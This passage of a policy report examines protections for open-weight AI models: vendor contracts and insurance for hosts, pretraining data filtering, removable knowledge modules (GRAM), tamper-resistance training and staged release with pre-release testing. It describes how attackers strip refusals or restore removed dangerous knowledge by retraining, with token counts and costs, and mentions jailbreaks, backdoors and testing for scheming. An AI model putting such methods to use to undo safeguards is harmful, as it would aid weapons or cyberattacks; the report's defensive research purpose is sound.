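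### Contracts, procurement and insurance

Large customers can demand more than the law requires. The law firm Akerman advises companies to ask whether their vendor agreements cover the risk of stripped models in the supply chain. A bank could require its host to share the hashes of the files it runs, name the registry entry for its monitor and report any change. Administrators on Microsoft Foundry can already restrict which models their staff use, so a company could limit staff to models with a current registry entry.

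These terms protect customers who want monitoring. When a host's customers want to avoid it, the pressure has to come from the host's suppliers. Even a company that hosts stripped models needs computers and a way to take payments, so cloud and payment companies could refuse to serve hosts that had no monitor or identity checks. But they would be using a great deal of private power over legal businesses, and a host could look for a less demanding supplier.

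A government could buy only from hosts that belong to a shared scheme. Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #4*, cites the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman's argument that the administration will use federal contracts as one way to impose its nominally voluntary vetting, with contractors passing the terms down to subcontractors. To affect misuse, a purchasing condition for hosts would have to cover their whole service, because otherwise they could monitor only government traffic.

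Insurance works only if a host could lose money. Suppose a host had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of having to pay a $50 million claim over a customer's misuse. The expected loss would be $50,000. At the reported $185 per million exchanges, probes for a billion exchanges would cost $185,000, so even a perfect monitor wouldn't pay for itself through a lower premium. If the possible claim were $500 million, probes would pay for themselves by preventing 37% of the expected loss. (The claims and their probability are invented for illustration.)

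The liability in the SAFE AI Act wouldn't create that incentive for most hosts. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would hold developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a customer deliberately used Kimi K3 to attack a hospital, the host wouldn't be the developer, and the attack wouldn't be an unintended action by the model. Insurers would have little reason to reward good monitoring unless Congress made hosts liable for failing to take reasonable precautions.

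## Which protections have to be built in before release?

On a private machine, beyond the reach of hosts and their monitors, the only protection left is whatever the developer put into the weights.

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it. FAR.AI's tests of Llama showed that a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, and an attacker who removes the refusals can use it.

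EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a post about a paper of the same name, explains the advantage of leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model: even when fully jailbroken, a model without bomb-making knowledge is unlikely to help anyone make a bomb. An attacker would first have to teach it the subject.

Developers have to decide on these protections early. Models gain most of their knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training on trillions of tokens, and Casper and colleagues say this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

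### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text. A simple program first searched every document for terms associated with biological threats and flagged about 8% of them. A small classifier could then screen the flagged documents and remove only those it rated dangerous, using less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

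Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder test that hid the answer choices, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models showed no overall decline in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant biology papers over about 10,000 steps (updates of the weights). The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it, whereas protections applied after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. Even harmless training on Wikipedia text quickly undid the later protections tested in this study, but it didn't restore the filtered knowledge. This difference matters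 to a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents.

The attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors, which costs about $100 at the $3 an hour per processor assumed earlier. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker could cheaply train for longer, but they expect good training data to be harder to get. The document collection they used and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though the documents are fairly harmless. The need for such data would probably delay an amateur much longer than a state laboratory with its own experts.

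An attacker can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. They failed to do so once the researchers added circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text. But no defence worked when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied passages. Someone who can find the right passage could often read it without the model's help, though an agent that searches hundreds of papers might still save them a lot of work.

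Filtering training data seems to work for specialised knowledge but much less well for general tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, trained on data with toxic text removed, and found that they didn't consistently resist retraining better than models trained on unfiltered data.

Later results are mixed:

- Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about weapons of mass destruction at Anthropic and cut accuracy on a harmful-capabilities test by 33%, measured from the level of guessing. On a four-choice test, that would be a fall from 55% to 45%, for example.
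- Wallace and colleagues found the filtering they tried on gpt-oss ineffective, according to Casper and colleagues, who suspect that details of the method matter a great deal.
- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. In models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced the unwanted ability more as the models grew.
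- The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life. Other researchers fine-tuned it on such genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) recounts.

### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering gives every user the same gaps, so a vaccine laboratory loses its virology along with everyone else. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a way round this, developed at the AI company AE Studio with Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer of the model for each dangerous subject. The layer then computes

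h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σ mᵢ × Eᵢ(h_in)

E₁ is the main part, which is always on. Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, the main part and the virology module both help predict the next word. This training always updates the module but only sometimes updates the main part, so most of the virology knowledge should end up in the module. The developer can delete the module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted laboratories.

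The main test used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Roland and colleagues measured each result against an ordinary model trained on everything:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to predict the text equally well / its full training

A ratio of 1 means no loss. In a small trial on children's stories, the ratio for one deleted topic was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never seen stories on it. The ratios for the remaining topics were 0.94 and 0.96. The 800-million-parameter model's results on the deleted subjects were also close to those from filtering, and its general performance stayed near that of the ordinary model.

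GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, while a method that tried to erase knowledge after training lost nearly all its effect. But the attack used only about 500,000 tokens, about one six-hundredth as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. AE Studio's chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, says the released model behaved as if it had never learned the material, even after simulated attacks. His claim holds for attacks of this size, but Roland and colleagues expect larger ones to recover part of the knowledge.

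Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind the ordinary model on the deleted subject and recovered less under attack. However, Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at that subject in absolute terms, and that absolute ability is what matters to a potential victim. The attack also stayed the same size as the models grew, so it became smaller relative to their original training.

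One GRAM training run with four modules gives 16 combinations of subjects, while filtering would need a separate run for each. GRAM also removed knowledge better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. The tests measured only how well models predict text, and nobody has yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions.

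The deleted modules would also need protecting. In the 800-million-parameter model, each has 49 million parameters, which would fit in a file of about 100 megabytes. If someone stole the virology module, anyone with the published weights could probably put it back.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Other methods leave the knowledge in the model and try to make it hard to reach. In one, developers simulate an attacker's retraining during their own training and adjust the model so that the attack fails.

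These defences have done badly in outside tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine attacks on 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences. They tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model, which matters because a defence may stop an attack at one learning rate and fail at another. They counted only results that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. Within that limit, the attacks pushed every model above 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale of harmful helpfulness.

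Some defences also damage the model. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR, a well-known defence, partly because in earlier tests it had made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

Starting the defence during pretraining seems to help. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text, then used some of it to train the model in reverse. Once every 50 ordinary steps, they made an update that in simplified form is

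θ ← θ + c × η × ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the model's error in predicting medical text, η for the usual step size and c for the strength of the suppression. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient ∇L to reduce the error, and adding it makes the predictions worse.

The table shows the results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The last two columns give the change in prediction error compared with an unfiltered model, so higher numbers mean more damage to useful ability.

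| Method | Medical tokens needed to undo it | General text | Biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.23 million | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Filtering and suppression during training | 2.09 million | +0.01 | +0.59 |

With suppression, the attack took about 20 times as long as with filtering alone, up from three times in the smallest model. But it still took only 2.09 million tokens, which is about 1.5 million words, or 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. After a longer attack, filtering words and phrases worked as well as suppression on medical questions.

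The 0.10 million tokens for filtering seem hard to reconcile with the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. Much of the difference probably comes from how each team defined a successful attack. Glarou and Jaggi counted training tokens until a model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model that had received no extra training on them. Some of that improvement can come from learning how such papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions about particular facts. A developer that advertises how many tokens its safeguard withstood should therefore say what the attacker was trying to achieve.

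### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, which makes the open-weight Inkling models, suggests that much dangerous biology depends on specific laboratory findings, such as protocols and reagents, which a model learns from particular documents. A developer can look for those documents and leave them out of the training data. Hacking depends more on reading code and working out how it could fail, which programmers also do when they fix bugs. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate hacking from bug fixing.

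Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro by filtering its training material. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber material from the text used in a middle stage of training and from the simulated tasks on which the model practised, but kept ordinary programming.

On Moonshot's cyber benchmark, K3.1 Pro scored less than ten points below the similar version without these measures and still beat its predecessor, according to The Indian Express. General progress in programming and reasoning presumably outweighed the capability lost to the filter.

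GRAM's results also don't show whether deleting its cybersecurity module stops a model from writing an exploit. The module was trained on research papers, and the tests measured only how well the model predicted such papers. Anthropic accepts that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

### Hosted access before the weights

If a developer can't remove a dangerous capability, it can choose when to publish the model and what to learn about it beforehand. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages. A limited group would first use the model through the developer's servers, and then the public would do so under monitoring. Vetted users could also fine-tune the model on those servers without receiving the files, and safety researchers would get access to its internals. The developer would publish the weights last, if the evidence supported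 it. Until then, it could still close an account or withdraw the model.

Security teams would also get time to repair weaknesses before attackers had unrestricted copies. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning through its Tinker service, so it has a commercial interest in that stage. The stage is still useful for safety because fine-tuning can draw out abilities that prompts alone don't.

Shared evaluation and monitoring would be most valuable during this period:

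| What testers or monitors find | What the developer can do before publishing | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A fine-tuned copy gives real help with a pathogen | Delete a module, retrain with a stricter filter, or keep the weights private | Warn people and improve the next model |
| A jailbreak defeats the refusals | Train against it and repeat the tests | Publish a repaired version, which users may ignore |
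| A scan finds a backdoor | Trace and remove its cause | Ask repositories and hosts to withdraw the files |
| An activation probe misses attacks in long prompts | Refit it and give it to every host before launch | Refit it, while some hosts run the model with the weak version |

Retraining with a stricter filter is the most expensive of these, since it may mean repeating pretraining. Modular training would suit staged release much better, because testers could examine the hosted model with each module on and off, and the developer could then decide which modules to delete.

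Recent releases have left little time for this. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so UK AISI and CAISI had at most 11 days to test it while the decision to publish could still change. For K3.1 Pro, they had 12 days. A host could train a probe in that time if Moonshot gave it the files early. Moonshot already does this so that hosts can check for technical faults. Long red-teaming exercises and studies of how people misuse the model would need more time.

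Finding little misuse during the hosted period is also weak evidence that publishing the weights is safe, because a careful attacker who knows they are due in two weeks can wait. Monitoring before release will mostly reveal casual misuse and ways around the safeguards, so testers still have to simulate attackers who wait for the weights.

Thinking Machines did this for Inkling and its smaller version. It trained copies to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI, which covered weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research, which covered scheming and sabotage. The company concluded that publishing was unlikely to add material risk, but it expects the question to become harder to answer as its models approach the frontier.

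### Can testing settle when to publish?

Amodei set out Anthropic's position on 27 July 2026, three days after the industry letter. He wants mandatory pre-release tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks on all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those of startups and universities, would be exempt. He argues that the tests should also settle how risky open weights are, and he names modular training as one promising way to reduce the risk. He opposes a ban partly because it would mainly bind legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to be the attackers.

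Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open weights with open-source software, which developers everywhere can study and improve. Amodei's strongest reply is that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. The comparison fits cybersecurity much better, because the same model can help defenders find and repair flaws.

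Anthropic keeps its weights private and competes with open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent company not to sign the letter, which OpenAI and Meta did sign. But the tests would cover Anthropic's models too. Amodei also says the tests would work only if they were global and included China. He thinks China might cooperate on the risk of biological weapons because it would also be in danger.

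Tests can measure what a model does, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that developers make this decision alone, without shared standards. For example, OpenAI ran its worst-case tests on gpt-oss, but DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

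The developers that do explain their decisions use different rules. Thinking Machines asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Read literally, that rule would let it publish a model as good at hacking as the best closed one. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing models and also checked it against its own "High" threshold.

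The limit a regulator chooses can decide whether a model may be published. With a hypothetical maximum score of 85% on Moonshot's cyber test, K3.1 Pro, at 81.0%, could be published, but the version without the safety measures, at 90.5%, could not. With a hypothetical maximum of 80%, neither could. The regulator would also have to specify whether testers should retrain the model first, and with how much data and computing power, because K3.1 Pro might pass in its released form but fail after an attacker retrains it.

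Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models and, in the future, some weights available only to verified users for approved purposes. They don't say how capable a model must be to fall into each tier. Thinking Machines says it also hasn't settled what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next, or what should stop it from advancing, and plans to publish more detailed criteria.
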